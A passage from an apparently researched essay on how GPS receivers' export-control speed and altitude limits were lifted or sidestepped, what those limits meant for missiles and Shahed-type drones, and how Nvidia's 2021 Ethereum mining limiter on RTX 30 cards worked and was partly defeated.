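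The Allstar's cap was in software, and removing it exposed a real but smaller limitation. Hardware also mattered, as the Orion's crystal showed, so people can easily blame the cap for failures it did not cause. In *L86 GNSS couldn't work properly above 1 mach velocity*, a member of a student rocket team described a flight at Mach 1.3 during which the receiver went from using ten satellites to one, and asked whether this was a restriction against military use. The answer on the forum listed the CoCom limits as 18,000 metres, 500 metres per second and 4 g. But Mach 1.3 is only about 440 metres per second, and no export threshold is based on acceleration. The rocket's acceleration of up to 13 g is a more likely explanation.

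A commercial tracker on an amateur rocket launched in February 2016 failed in a similar way. *Tracking Rockets with GNSS-SDR* (Hahn, 2017) reports that the tracker lost its position at launch and regained it only when the parachute opened about 30 seconds later. The rocket's top speed was about 350 metres per second, so it could not have climbed much above 10 km in that time and was never near either limit.

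### Receivers sold without the cap

The simplest option for users who need more speed and altitude is to buy a receiver with no cap, which makers have offered for decades. *Export laws don't just affect crypto* (Green, 1996) quotes the small print of a receiver's specification sheet, which offered American buyers options for higher altitude and for speeds up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour. That is almost 13 km per second, more than Earth's escape velocity. Bull and colleagues chose the Allstar partly because it was cheap and "readily available with waivers to COCOM limits".

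Satellite builders can now buy such receivers from a catalogue. The Belgian maker Septentrio advertises a "possibility to remove COCOM limits" in *GNSS receivers for orbit positioning and time*, for satellites that travel at almost 8 km per second. Spacemanic sells *Celeste*, a receiver for CubeSats (small satellites built from 10 cm units), for 5,200 euros and markets it as "ITAR free". It has flown on more than five missions.

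### Replacing the firmware

Before cheap space receivers were common, research groups had a strong financial reason to adapt ordinary ones. *Cube Satellites* (Rothacher, 2017) compares a receiver built for precise measurement in space, which cost about 500,000 euros, weighed 3 kg and used 15 watts, with a u-blox module that cost about 200 euros, weighed 8 grams and used 80 milliwatts. Rothacher's team at ETH Zurich planned to fly four u-blox modules on a CubeSat for the Swiss company Astrocast.

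Their list of firmware changes began with removing the height and speed limits and widening the Doppler search. The later changes had nothing to do with export rules. The software that predicts the receiver's next position had to allow for orbital motion. The correction for the ionosphere, the layer of charged particles that delays GPS signals, had to change because a satellite has only part of that layer above it.

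The satellite was launched in December 2018. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2020), which supported the experiment, reported that the satellite could fix its position in orbit to better than 5 metres. Müller and colleagues, whose 2024 study Tschofen summarises, analysed more than a year of data from eight Astrocast satellites and found less consistent results, with errors ranging from a few metres to several tens of metres. Careful processing on the ground can do much better with the same receivers. In *Precise Orbit Determination of Satellites with Low-Cost, Single Frequency Receivers in raPPPid*, the measurements differed from the fitted orbit by a few decimetres.

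u-blox was a partner in Rothacher's project. It also prepared the newer ZED-F9P receiver that Tschofen tested, removing the speed limit, switching off the atmospheric corrections and allowing the use of satellites below the horizon. Tschofen obtained positions accurate to within metres from the code alone, although the company cautioned that the firmware was not meant for high-precision work in space.

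DLR went further and wrote most of its own receiver software. It could do so because Mitel, which made the Orion's chips, had sold a development kit with sample source code for a simple receiver. DLR's later Phoenix receiver ran a descendant of that software on a commercial circuit board from the Australian company Sigtec. The board accepted new software through an ordinary serial port. Markgraf and Montenbruck's *Phoenix-HD* lists the new tracking loops among the most important changes. In a simulator, the receiver could follow accelerations above 15 g.

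The new loops still could not find the signals again after losing them during a launch. DLR solved this by storing the planned flight path in the receiver, as up to 15 short curves. Once a second, the receiver calculated the rocket's expected position and speed. It then used that result to predict the Doppler shift of each satellite's signal, so it no longer had to search the whole range of possible shifts. The Phoenix first flew in late 2004, on a German-Brazilian rocket launched from Alcântara in Brazil. The receiver could also predict where the rocket would land if its motor stopped at that moment, which helps a safety officer decide whether to abort.

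Height alone has not stopped suitable receivers from working. In 2001 a GPS experiment flew on AO-40, an amateur radio satellite whose orbit rose from 1,000 to 58,800 km, well above the GPS satellites. Moreau, Bauer and colleagues found in *Preliminary Results of the GPS Flight Experiment* that the receiver regularly returned observations from all around the orbit without being given a starting position.

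### Receivers made of software

A user can also avoid capped products altogether by using a software receiver. A general-purpose radio digitises the signal, and a program on an ordinary computer searches for satellites, tracks them and calculates the position. If the program is open source, users can change any part of it, so no maker can enforce a limit.

Hahn worked on one of these for the 2016 rocket, which the rocket builder Paul Breed had designed. A cheap radio dongle and a stick-sized computer in the nose cone recorded the raw signal, and Hahn processed the recording after the flight. At first the open-source program GNSS-SDR did no better than the commercial tracker and lost every satellite at ignition. Hahn posted the data online, and a Reddit user spotted interference that began at lift-off. After Hahn filtered it out, GNSS-SDR recovered about 15 seconds of positions from late in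 the flight. An older program, SoftGNSS, followed the rocket from the ground to its highest point after Hahn fixed a number of bugs in it.

A single flight at around Mach 1 is little evidence of how the method would perform in the range where the cap applies, so Hahn simulated the signals that a receiver would pick up on the SS-520-4, a small Japanese rocket able to reach orbit. *Simulating GPS with LimeSDR and Receiving it with an RTL-SDR* describes how the same type of radio dongle received these signals and passed them to SoftGNSS for decoding. The simulation did not include vibration, overheating or a tumbling antenna, so it tested the effect of speed but not of other launch conditions.

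Universities have flown more capable versions. Lightsey, Humphreys and colleagues built FOTON, a low-cost software receiver, at the University of Texas and Cornell, and flew it on a sounding rocket in 2012 (*Demonstration of a Space Capable Miniature Dual Frequency GNSS Receiver*).

### Why so few users needed a bypass

The makers cooperated in most of these cases, so hardly any of them is a bypass. NASA obtained the Allstar with a waiver, u-blox itself prepared Tschofen's receiver, and DLR built on code that a chip maker had supplied for the purpose. Quectel lifted its altitude limit for one customer who asked. Hahn left the commercial tracker unmodified and assembled a different receiver.

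The limits lie beyond almost everything people do with GPS. Cars, ships, phones and airliners never approach 1,000 knots or 18 km. Balloonists were the only large group of hobbyists affected by the altitude limit, and they needed only a different product or, with u-blox, a different setting. A maker whose receivers cut off when either limit is exceeded loses those customers to one whose receivers do not. mag made that argument to Quectel, pointing out that u-blox's ZED-F9P worked up to 80 km.

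Satellites always exceed the limits, but their builders are few and deal directly with suppliers. For them, 5,200 euros is a small part of a mission's cost. Altering a cheap receiver without the maker's help would save the builders some money but leave them to solve the Doppler and ionosphere problems themselves.

Amateur rocket builders whose vehicles fly faster than about 500 metres per second have the best reason to want a bypass, but even they can often manage without one. They mostly need GPS to find the rocket after it lands, and a capped receiver can regain its position once the parachute opens, as the tracker on Breed's rocket did. Removing the cap would not help during the fast part of the flight if the receiver had already lost the satellites because of the acceleration.

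Some newer receivers would also be harder to alter. The MAX-M10N-00B has upgradeable firmware but runs only signed images, which rules out custom software like DLR's on the Sigtec board. The u-blox data sheet lists this check as a security feature, alongside defences against jamming and false signals, and does not connect it with export limits.

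## What the GPS limits did to missiles and drones

Governments adopted the speed and altitude limits to keep civilian receivers from guiding missiles. The limits' effect depends on how much accuracy an uncapped receiver would have added to a missile, and on whether the weapons armies fire ever reach 1,000 knots or 60,000 feet.

### What GPS adds to a ballistic missile

A simple ballistic missile steers only while its engine burns. For the Scud B, the Soviet design behind most of the missiles in developing countries, that is about 70 seconds. The missile then coasts, so its speed and direction at burnout, the moment the engine stops, largely decide where it lands. Over a flat Earth with no air, a missile that burns out at speed V and at an angle γ above the horizon travels a distance R = V² sin 2γ / g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A small error δV in the speed moves the impact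 point by

δR ≈ (2V sin 2γ / g) · δV

In 1995 Pace and colleagues applied this formula to a missile with a range of 600 km that burns out at 2,400 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. The formula gives a miss of about 490 metres for every metre per second of error, which they round to 500. At burnout the missile is flying more than four times as fast as the old cap allowed, so a capped receiver would have shut down before its measurement mattered most.

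Some analysts had suggested that GPS could make Scuds ten times as accurate. To test this, Pace and colleagues estimated every source of error for a Scud B fired 300 km and for a No Dong, a North Korean missile based on the Scud, fired 1,000 km. The table gives their estimates in metres, first along the flight path and then across it, and combines three kinds of instrument error in one row.

| Source of error | Scud B (along / across) | No Dong (along / across) |
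|---|---|---|
| Launch position and alignment | 100 / 300 | 100 / 900 |
| Guidance instruments during the burn | 170 / 350 | 410 / 1,030 |
| Engine cutoff | 400 / 100 | 800 / 200 |
| Re-entry into the atmosphere | 440 / 360 | 900 / 1,100 |
| Location of the target | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest ones account for most of the total. With the Scud's combined errors, half of the missiles land within about 730 metres of the target. For the No Dong, the distance is 1,850 metres.

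The team then assumed that GPS would remove all the error in the first two rows, which was generous to the attacker. On that assumption, the Scud's error across the path falls from about 600 to 390 metres, but its error along the path falls only from about 640 to 600. The Scud's overall error falls by about 20 percent, to roughly 580 metres, and the No Dong's by about 25 percent, to roughly 1,400 metres.

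Engine cutoff shows why the gain is so small. When the guidance system orders the engine to stop, the valves close a little early or late and some thrust lingers. By the formula above, the Scud's 400 metres of cutoff error corresponds to a speed error of just over 1 metre per second. Pace and colleagues put the velocity error of the civilian GPS signal at 0.3 metres per second, so a receiver could detect the mistake, but a Scud has no engine left to correct it. Adding small correcting engines and halving the re-entry and targeting errors would cut the Scud's miss by a further 40 percent or so. The team thought these improvements in rocketry would be beyond many developing countries for some time.

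Part of even the 20 percent was available with a capped receiver, because a launch truck stands still on the ground, where no limit applies. Pace and colleagues note that GPS makes mobile missiles more lethal by giving the crew their exact launch position.

Better missiles gain more from GPS. The team's 600 km missile had a separating warhead and thrusters to line it up for re-entry, so less of its error came from sources that GPS cannot correct. With the ordinary civilian signal, its miss distance fell from 600 metres to about 215. Good accelerometers would leave a velocity error of 1 metre per second, which at a range of 10,000 km would make the warhead land about 1,900 metres beyond or short of the target. GPS would cut that miss to about a third.

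The cap therefore denied the most to the most advanced programmes, which are also the most likely to have engineers who can build their own receivers. Intercontinental missiles also carry nuclear warheads, and Pace and colleagues point out that a new nuclear power would not need GPS-level accuracy to do great damage with them.

### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile flies under power for most of the way and needs guidance throughout. Without GPS it would rely mainly on an inertial navigation system, which works out its position from accelerations and turns measured on board, and small errors in those measurements accumulate. Pace and colleagues compared three grades of inertial system with civilian GPS. The worst, whose gyroscopes drifted by 10 degrees an hour, became less accurate than GPS almost at once. The middle grade, at 1 degree an hour, did so after about two minutes, and the best,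 at 0.1 degrees an hour, after about ten, in which time a missile flying at 250 metres per second would cover 150 km.

The best of the three inertial systems was under American export control, and the middle one was close to the best a developing country could legally buy. A cheap civilian GPS receiver supplied the long-range accuracy that the controls on inertial systems were meant to withhold. A typical cruise missile flies too low and too slowly to trigger the receiver's limits.

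The damage such a missile could do depended on the target. Pace and colleagues modelled one carrying 125 kg of explosive and diving almost vertically. The civilian signal was accurate enough for attacks on ports, warehouses and airfields, but not on a sturdy industrial building. A missile with a chemical, biological or nuclear warhead could miss by hundreds of metres and still be effective.

The team named GPS-guided cruise missiles as the most serious future threat from hostile use of the system, but judged the threat at the time to be minor. This was partly because a likely adversary had tens of precision weapons, or at most a few hundred, and would need two to six for each important target.

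### Civilian receivers in long-range drones

That assumption about quantity has not held. By the end of 2025, Russia was making about 3,000 Shahed-type drones a month, according to Ukrainian Air Force statistics cited in The Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*. The Shahed is an Iranian design that flies to coordinates entered before launch and explodes on impact. Russia calls its version the Geran. The Open Source Munitions Portal's *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs* puts the price at $20,000 to $50,000 and the range of the larger model at 2,000 km or more. The first confirmed Shahed attack was on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019.

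These drones are slow, and even the jet-powered versions that Russia introduced to escape interceptors stay well inside the old limits. The most extreme, the K5-K variant of the Geran-5, has a ceiling of 6 km, a third of the old altitude limit, according to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5 are manufactured*.

| Drone | Speed | Share of the old speed limit (515 m/s) |
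|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 / Geran-2 | 180 km/h (50 m/s) | 10% |
| Shahed-238, jet-powered | 520 km/h (144 m/s) | 28% |
| Geran-5, first version | 500–600 km/h (139–167 m/s) | 27–32% |
| Geran-5 K5-K, peak in some manoeuvres | 1,000 km/h (278 m/s) | 54% |

These weapons have often used ordinary commercial receivers. *UAV "GERAN-2" (Shahed-136) Ы-1276*, an entry in Ukrainian military intelligence's War & Sanctions database, documents a u-blox NEO-M9N module on the navigation board of a downed Geran-2. Another Geran carried a module from the Chinese brand Beitian, according to Militarnyi's *Russian “Shahed-136” received updated satellite navigation system*.

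u-blox has forbidden the use of its products in weapons since 2002 and binds its distributors to that rule by contract. After seeing photographs of its chips in an Iranian drone, u-blox (2023) concluded that someone had taken the circuit board out of a finished product, such as an electric bicycle or a pet tracker, and refitted it. A contract with a distributor does not reach the owner of a second-hand bicycle. The chips were not under embargo either, as a u-blox manager told reporters in CBS News' *Russia is bombarding Ukraine with drones guided by U.S.-made technology*. The manager could not rule out that distributors were passing them on to Russia.

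Many of the other Western parts that investigators have listed are general-purpose chips, so they are better evidence about supply routes than about receivers. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons recovered from war zones, reported in November 2022 that Iranian drones contained many recently made components, mostly from companies based in the United States. The supply continued into 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) reports that a Russian Geran-4 drone shot down in August 2026 had 12 parts with legible production dates, all from 2024 or later and seven from 2026.

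There is less evidence from Yemen. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2022) found that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country, assembled most types of drone locally, using commercial engines and electronics bought abroad through intermediaries. That finding covered electronics in general and did not single out GPS receivers. The *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) has no detailed weapons analysis because the panel's arms expert had not yet been appointed.

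The receivers in these drones worked as their makers intended, at speeds the limits allow, without any bypass. A lower speed limit would not have helped, because a Geran-2 flies more slowly than an airliner, a light aircraft or a high-speed train, and any limit low enough to disable its receiver would also have disabled receivers in all of those.

The drones needed protection from jamming. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare neutralised nearly half of the Gerans launched in some night attacks, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. An antenna with several elements can counter jamming by cancelling signals from the jammer's direction. Four elements can cancel three sources of interference, and eight can cancel seven. Gerans went from four elements in 2023 to 16 in 2025, and a 32-element antenna was found in a downed Geran-4 in autumn 2026, according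 to The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company*.

Antennas of this kind fell under the stricter American export controls from the start, but drone makers still got them. Iran built its own, and some Iranian-made Gerans carried arrays from the Canadian company Tallysman, according to Long War Journal's *More Evidence That Russia’s Making Iranian Drones*. Russia developed the Kometa, which investigators also found in kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, according to Conflict Armament Research's *Russia develops guidance modules for air-dropped munitions*. The Chinese company Harxon became the largest supplier. Nordsint's *Geraniums in Bloom* (2026) reports that Harxon's antennas left China labelled as agricultural parts and that, together with a shell company's antennas, they made up most of the satellite-navigation systems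 in recent Geran wreckage.

Weeden notes that American rules restrict the sale of commercial receivers hardened against jamming and false signals. Unlike the speed limits, these controls can make it harder for civilians to protect themselves against such attacks, which were affecting more than 1,500 airline flights a day in 2024.

### Other countries' satellites

When the limits first appeared, GPS was the main satellite positioning system for civilian users, and the United States could in principle degrade or withhold its signal. Pace and colleagues warned in 1995 that the American monopoly on precise positioning would not last. Russia's GLONASS was already in orbit, and Europe began its Galileo programme in 1999. American officials tried to talk the Europeans out of it, but according to Weeden this only strengthened their resolve. China's BeiDou also covers the whole world, and a modern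 smartphone uses all four systems at once.

The cap still applies to receivers that use other satellite navigation systems, because the American speed test now covers them too. But the United States can no longer stop a drone with a multi-system receiver from navigating by switching off GPS, since the drone would use the other systems. CBS News reported that Russian drones already use Western-made chips to receive GLONASS, and Ukrainian officials counted at least six American companies that make compatible chips.

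Russia and China can make receivers as well as satellites, and a state that supplies its own weapons factories needs no export licence. The cap restrains only buyers who depend on someone else's receivers. McNeff, in *GPS and GNSS*, compares satellite navigation with atomic energy and the internet, which also have both civilian and military uses. In McNeff's view, governments controlled atomic energy fairly well, while satellite navigation spread like the internet, "virtually without constraint".

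The new systems still left defenders a way to jam civilian receivers. The United States and the European Union agreed in 2004 to make their civilian signals interoperable, and the other operators later moved in the same direction. The civilian signals therefore sit close together in frequency and apart from the military ones, so one jammer can block all of them without affecting military users. Drone makers have begun to use more frequencies in response. The Iranian receiver in a Shahed examined in 2025 used a second civilian band, L5, as well as the main one, according to UNN's *The HUR showed the innards of the modernized Shahed 136*.

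### Selective Availability

The United States also had a restriction that did affect slow weapons, a deliberate error in the public GPS signal called Selective Availability. The military shifted the satellites' clocks at random and falsified the orbital positions they broadcast. This worsened a civilian receiver's horizontal accuracy from 20 or 30 metres to about 100, measured as the error that 95 percent of measurements stay within.

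Pace and colleagues found that Selective Availability had almost no effect on the accuracy of Scuds and No Dongs, whose other errors were much larger. It increased the miss distance of a more advanced 600 km missile from about 160 metres to 215. It mattered most against cruise missiles aimed at small, hard targets, but only if the attacker had no other source of accuracy.

Attackers could use differential GPS to remove most of the deliberate error. An operator puts a receiver at a precisely surveyed point and compares that position with the one GPS reports. The operator uses the difference to work out the error in each satellite's signal, then broadcasts corrections to nearby receivers. This also removed some natural errors and brought accuracy to 5 or 10 metres. The US Coast Guard was building a network of such transmitters for ships. Pace and colleagues simulated 13 transmitters in north-east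 Asia, each radiating 120 watts, and found that they covered large areas, especially at night, when radio waves reflect off the upper atmosphere.

The Department of Transportation went further with the Wide Area Augmentation System, which sends corrections to aircraft from satellites. The department needed the corrections because the deliberate error made GPS hard to use for air navigation. The Department of Defense considered the system a threat to national security.

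The error introduced by Selective Availability also affected American forces, who used civilian receivers, probably in the tens of thousands. The government turned it off during the Gulf War of 1990–91 and again during the 1994 operation in Haiti, even though an enemy might have used GPS in both. In March 1996 the Clinton administration decided to end Selective Availability within ten years and to develop ways of denying GPS in a particular area instead. The Department of Defense turned the error off in May 2000, about six years before that deadline.

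Selective Availability and the speed limits had such different outcomes mainly because they affected different numbers of people. Selective Availability's deliberate error inconvenienced every civilian user every day, which created a market for corrections that anyone, including an enemy, could use. The speed limits inconvenienced a few balloonists and rocket builders, so nobody built a public service to defeat them.

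### The case that the limits still helped

The limits may have delayed missile programmes and made them more expensive. The rocket and satellite teams that obtained uncapped receivers mostly got them from the maker or with its help, so they had to say who they were. A covert missile programme would want to avoid that. It could try to alter a capped receiver, but it would also have to make the receiver hold its signals through a violent launch, which proved the harder task on research rockets. This argument is weaker now than it was in the 1990s, because anyone can download an open-source receiver and change its code.

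A numerical limit also helps customs officers and prosecutors, because a laboratory can test whether a receiver works above 600 metres per second. An American prosecutor would still have to show that the exporter knowingly broke the rule, but would not have to trace the receiver to a missile. The drone cases show how hard enforcement is without such a limit. The parts have innocent uses and pass through several countries, and CBS News found no evidence that the manufacturers had knowingly let them reach Russia or Iran.

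The limits burdened civilians so little that even a small benefit could justify them, but it is hard to show that there was one. If Scud-type missiles rarely carried GPS, the cap might be the reason, or the 20 percent gain in accuracy might have been too small to make it worthwhile. The second explanation seems more likely for Scuds, judging by Pace and colleagues' figures. The question remains open for better short-range missiles, because the same figures show that GPS would have cut their miss distance by almost two-thirds.

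In early 2024, Conflict Armament Research documented one of the newer North Korean ballistic missiles, probably a KN-23 or KN-24, that had been found in Ukraine. It contained more than 290 foreign electronic components, three-quarters of them linked to American companies. A programme that can buy so many parts abroad could probably have found the parts for a receiver too. That weakens the case that the cap had a lasting effect, but it may still have delayed North Korea or forced it to accept a worse alternative.

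Records of what a missile programme tried to buy, and what it gave up on, would help show how the GPS limits affected it, but there would still be no proper comparison group. Many manufacturers cap every receiver they sell, and members of the Missile Technology Control Regime use the same export-control list, so no otherwise similar missile builders could simply order uncapped receivers from a catalogue.

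## How Nvidia's mining limiter worked

NVIDIA chose to cap its gaming cards during a shortage, when miners and gamers wanted the same cards. No export rule required the cap, and the company had its own reasons for keeping the two groups apart.

### Why NVIDIA wanted miners to buy something else

NVIDIA released the first cards of its RTX 30 series in September 2020, while the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, was climbing. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) reported that by May 2021 neither NVIDIA nor AMD could make enough cards to meet demand. Miners could outbid most gamers because mining earned back the price of a card. TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* cites a calculator's estimate that one RTX 3070 made more than $180 a month in profit. Miners were only part of the problem. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its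 cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* pointed to strong demand for PC parts in general and expected a scramble for the RTX 3060 on its first day, even with the limiter.

In February 2021, NVIDIA said that halving the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining speed would make it less desirable to miners and leave more cards for gamers. In May, the company extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. The announcement, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* by NVIDIA's Wuebbling, added that gamers would get better prices.

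NVIDIA had wanted to separate miners from gamers for years. In 2017 the price of ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800, and miners bought gaming cards in large numbers. The *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022), issued by the SEC, the American securities regulator, found that senior managers wanted to capture the demand from miners while protecting the gaming business from them, so the company launched its first line of mining-only cards. The SEC also found that NVIDIA had failed to disclose how much miners were contributing to the growth of its gaming revenue. NVIDIA agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

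In 2017 Nvidia offered miners a separate product but left its gaming cards unchanged, so miners could buy whichever they preferred. The 2021 limiter gave them a reason to switch from gaming cards to mining products.

In May, Smith again pointed to NVIDIA's commercial interest in charging miners more and in keeping used gaming cards off the market when the boom ended. Used cards had helped cause a glut in 2018. A commenter under Smith's article, GoldenBullet, recalled selling about $15,000 worth of a brother's old mining cards in 2019 to buyers who "got excellent deals". Another commenter, ZoZo, thought that avoiding another glut was NVIDIA's main motive by far.

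It is impossible to tell from the announcements which motive mattered most, since a limiter that worked would have helped both gamers and shareholders. NVIDIA also had commercial reasons to care about gamers. Gaming brought in $3.06 billion of its $6.51 billion revenue in the quarter to 1 August 2021, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*, and a gamer who could not find a card for a year might buy a games console instead.

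### Ethash

Ethereum's *EIP-1057*, a proposal to change the mining algorithm, describes two ways to discourage custom mining chips. One is to make the calculation need a lot of memory and a lot of bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can move to and from memory each second). The other is to make the calculation so general that an ordinary computer is the best hardware for it. Ethereum's designers chose the first when they built Ethash.

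According to Ethereum's specification, the dataset, a table that every miner had to hold, started at 1 GiB (1,024 MiB) and grew by about 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks. Ethereum reached block 12 million in March 2021, shortly after the RTX 3060 went on sale. After 400 increases, the dataset was about 1,024 + 400 × 8 = 4,224 MiB, or a little over 4 GiB.

To try one nonce, a graphics card does the following:

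1. It hashes the block's data together with the nonce into 64 bytes, and writes them out twice to fill a 128-byte block called the mix.
2. It uses the mix to calculate a position in the dataset, and reads the 128 bytes stored there.
3. It blends those bytes into the mix with simple multiplications and bit operations.
4. It repeats the reading and blending until it has made 64 reads.
5. It compresses the mix, hashes it together with the result of the first step, and compares the answer with the target.

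Each position depends on the data from the previous read, so a card cannot fetch all 64 pieces at once. It can only work on many nonces side by side, which graphics cards do well. One attempt reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes. If the card's memory can deliver B bytes a second, its hash rate h therefore has a ceiling:

h ≤ B / 8,192

The RTX 3060's memory delivers 360 billion bytes a second, so the card cannot exceed about 44 MH/s without faster memory. The CMP 170HX, the mining card that Xing tested, came close to the limit set by its own memory. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review of the card by the hardware enthusiast niconiconi, measured its bandwidth at 1,355 billion bytes a second, for which the formula gives 165 MH/s. Xing lists the card's hash rate as 164 MH/s, so a faster processor would have added almost nothing.

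A miner could in theory avoid storing the dataset by calculating each entry when it was needed, but the specification makes that very slow. Each 64-byte entry depends on 256 reads from a smaller table called the cache, which took up about 66 MiB in March 2021, so the miner would have to read 256 times as much data for each attempt. Computers that only check a winning nonce do use the cache, because they need just 128 entries, not billions a second.

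### Why mining is easy to recognise

Smith attributed the limiter's accuracy to the nature of Ethash mining, which is limited by memory bandwidth and consists almost entirely of random memory reads. Games also read a great deal of memory, but neighbouring pixels usually need neighbouring data, which the chip can keep in its caches and reuse. Ethash's next read can fall anywhere in a 4 GiB table, so caches hardly help. While mining at 44 MH/s, an RTX 3060 would continuously make about 2.8 billion such reads a second without using its graphics circuits.

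Miners could not alter the calculation itself, so any mining program had to include the 64 reads. They could mix in other work to disguise the pattern, but that work took up time or bandwidth and slowed the mining. The disguise therefore helped only if it slowed the card by less than half, which was the reduction the limiter imposed.

The RTX 3060 could still mine some other coins at full speed because its limiter was tuned to detect Ethash, and those coins' algorithms use memory differently.

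### Detection and throttling

NVIDIA described the trigger in only one sentence, in its February announcement, saying that the driver would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm. It did not name them. A driver could look for them in the program that the miner loads onto the card or in the memory traffic that the program causes. Smith's explanation suggests the traffic, but Smith is an outsider. Traffic would also have been the better choice, because a miner can alter a program's code without changing its speed much, but the memory reads are fixed.

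A false alarm would have been a serious fault, since a gamer or scientist would have lost performance for no reason. Smith had not seen the limiter trigger in any other use of the RTX 3060. NVIDIA told Smith that the later limited cards matched the originals in games and general computing. These reports partly address the worry Tallis raised in February about innocent programs, though a reviewer's tests cover only a small sample of what people run on graphics cards.

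NVIDIA did not explain why it chose to halve the hash rate rather than block mining altogether. A milder cap does less harm if it triggers by mistake. It also leaves some income for gamers who mine overnight, customers NVIDIA would not have wanted to lose.

The limiter cut a professional miner's profit by more than half, because it halved revenue but not the cost of electricity. The calculator's breakdown is not known, but if the RTX 3070's profit of $180 a month came from $200 of revenue and $20 of electricity, half the revenue would leave $80, or somewhat more if the slowed card used less power. Mining with the limiter can still be profitable when electricity is cheap and ether is expensive. AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA to Introduce a New GeForce RTX 3060 GPU SKU* that many people found the RTX 3060 made money even with the limiter working.

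### The check between driver, chip and firmware

The secure handshake that Del Rizzo described in a Twitter reply to Smith, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was meant to stop miners from bypassing the limiter by changing the driver. NVIDIA first told PC Gamer only that "the software cannot be hacked to remove the limiter", without mentioning the handshake. The company then mentioned the handshake and said more precisely that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver.

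NVIDIA never published how the handshake worked. The firmware might, for example, have checked that the driver had NVIDIA's signature, so that the card would not work properly with an edited driver.

This arrangement protects against tampering by outsiders, but not against NVIDIA itself signing a driver that lacks the limiter, and within weeks the company released one by mistake. Two German test sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that an RTX 3060 mined at full speed with driver 470.05. TechPowerUp concluded from their tests that the limiter had been "purely driver based" and that NVIDIA's claim of a handshake was untrue.

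The tests support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. They show that the code that detected and slowed mining was in the driver, as NVIDIA had said in its original announcement, and that the firmware did not require that code. They do not show that the handshake was missing, because a genuine NVIDIA driver would have passed an authenticity check. A driver modified by someone other than NVIDIA would have been a better test of the handshake.

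The revised cards of May 2021 closed part of this gap. Their firmware required a minimum driver version (466.71 for the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, according to Smith), so owners could no longer go back to an older driver that had no limiter. Chip makers use a similar rule to stop owners from reinstalling old firmware, and NVIDIA applied it to the driver on the host computer.

Requiring driver 466.71 or later would not by itself have blocked driver 470.05, which has a higher number. Wccftech reported that the revised cards also had new variants of the chips. A driver normally works only with the chips on its own list, so a driver released before the new variants may not have run on them. NVIDIA did not confirm that it changed the chips to block older drivers, but the change would have had that effect.

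### From the first RTX 3060 to version 3

NVIDIA did not apply the limiter to cards it had already sold. It told PC Gamer in February that it was not limiting the performance of existing GPUs, and repeated this in May. Adding the limiter through an update would have taken away performance that buyers had paid for.

NVIDIA's partners, the companies that build and sell the finished cards, labeled the new versions of existing models "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on boxes and in shop listings. NVIDIA presented the label as a courtesy to gamers. Smith suspected that the law also required it, because the new cards had a limitation that the original cards of the same name did not. The specifications and prices stayed the same, according to Wccftech. The RTX 3060 had carried the limiter since its release, so its revised version needed no new label.

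Miners called the limiter on the first RTX 3060 version 1 and the May 2021 revision version 2. Version 3 arrived in January 2022 with two new cards, the RTX 3050 and an RTX 3080 with 12 GB of memory. NVIDIA did not document the differences between versions, so what outsiders know about them comes mostly from people who were trying to bypass the limiter.

| Card | First sold | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
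| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | None |
| RTX 3080 (10 GB) | September 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3070 | October 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | December 2020 | Late May 2021 |
| RTX 3060 | February 2021 | From release, revised in mid-May 2021 |
| RTX 3080 (12 GB) | January 2022 | From release (version 3) |
| RTX 3050 | January 2022 | From release (version 3) |

The RTX 3090 was the fastest of these cards and had no limiter. Smith attributed this to its $1,500 list price, which gave miners a poorer return than the RTX 3080 or 3060 Ti, so fewer of them wanted it. Even so, at the $15 a day that Smith and Cutress had reported in February, the card would have earned back its list price in 100 days. But few gamers were shopping at that price, so leaving the RTX 3090 without a limiter did little to undermine NVIDIA's stated aim.

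Over 80 percent of the RTX 30 series cards that NVIDIA shipped in the quarter ending 1 August 2021 had the limiter, although versions of the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti with the limiter had only begun shipping in late May. The figure excludes cards that miners or shops already had.

### Cards that were good only for mining

On the day it announced the limiter, NVIDIA also announced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP). NVIDIA kept the mining speed of these cards and removed or slowed other functions.

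CMP cards have no display outputs, so an owner cannot plug a monitor into one. NVIDIA said that removing the outputs improved airflow and let miners pack the cards more tightly, and that a lower peak voltage and clock frequency made them more efficient. These changes help in a room full of mining machines, but they also made a retired CMP card of little use to a gamer.

NVIDIA first announced four models, the 30HX, 40HX, 50HX and 90HX. The CMP 170HX appeared later in 2021 with almost no publicity, and HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Is Ready To Mine Mountains Of Ethereum* that it could not find the card on NVIDIA's website. HEXUS found it at a shop in Dubai for $4,500, with discounts for bulk orders. The table gives the listed hash rates of three models and the typical 2021 prices that Xing collected from third parties. The last column is the midpoint of the price range divided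 by the hash rate.

| Card | Hash rate | Price in 2021 | Price per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMP 30HX | 26 MH/s | $700–800 | $29 |
| CMP 40HX | 36 MH/s | $600–700 | $18 |
| CMP 170HX | 164 MH/s | $4,000–5,000 | $27 |

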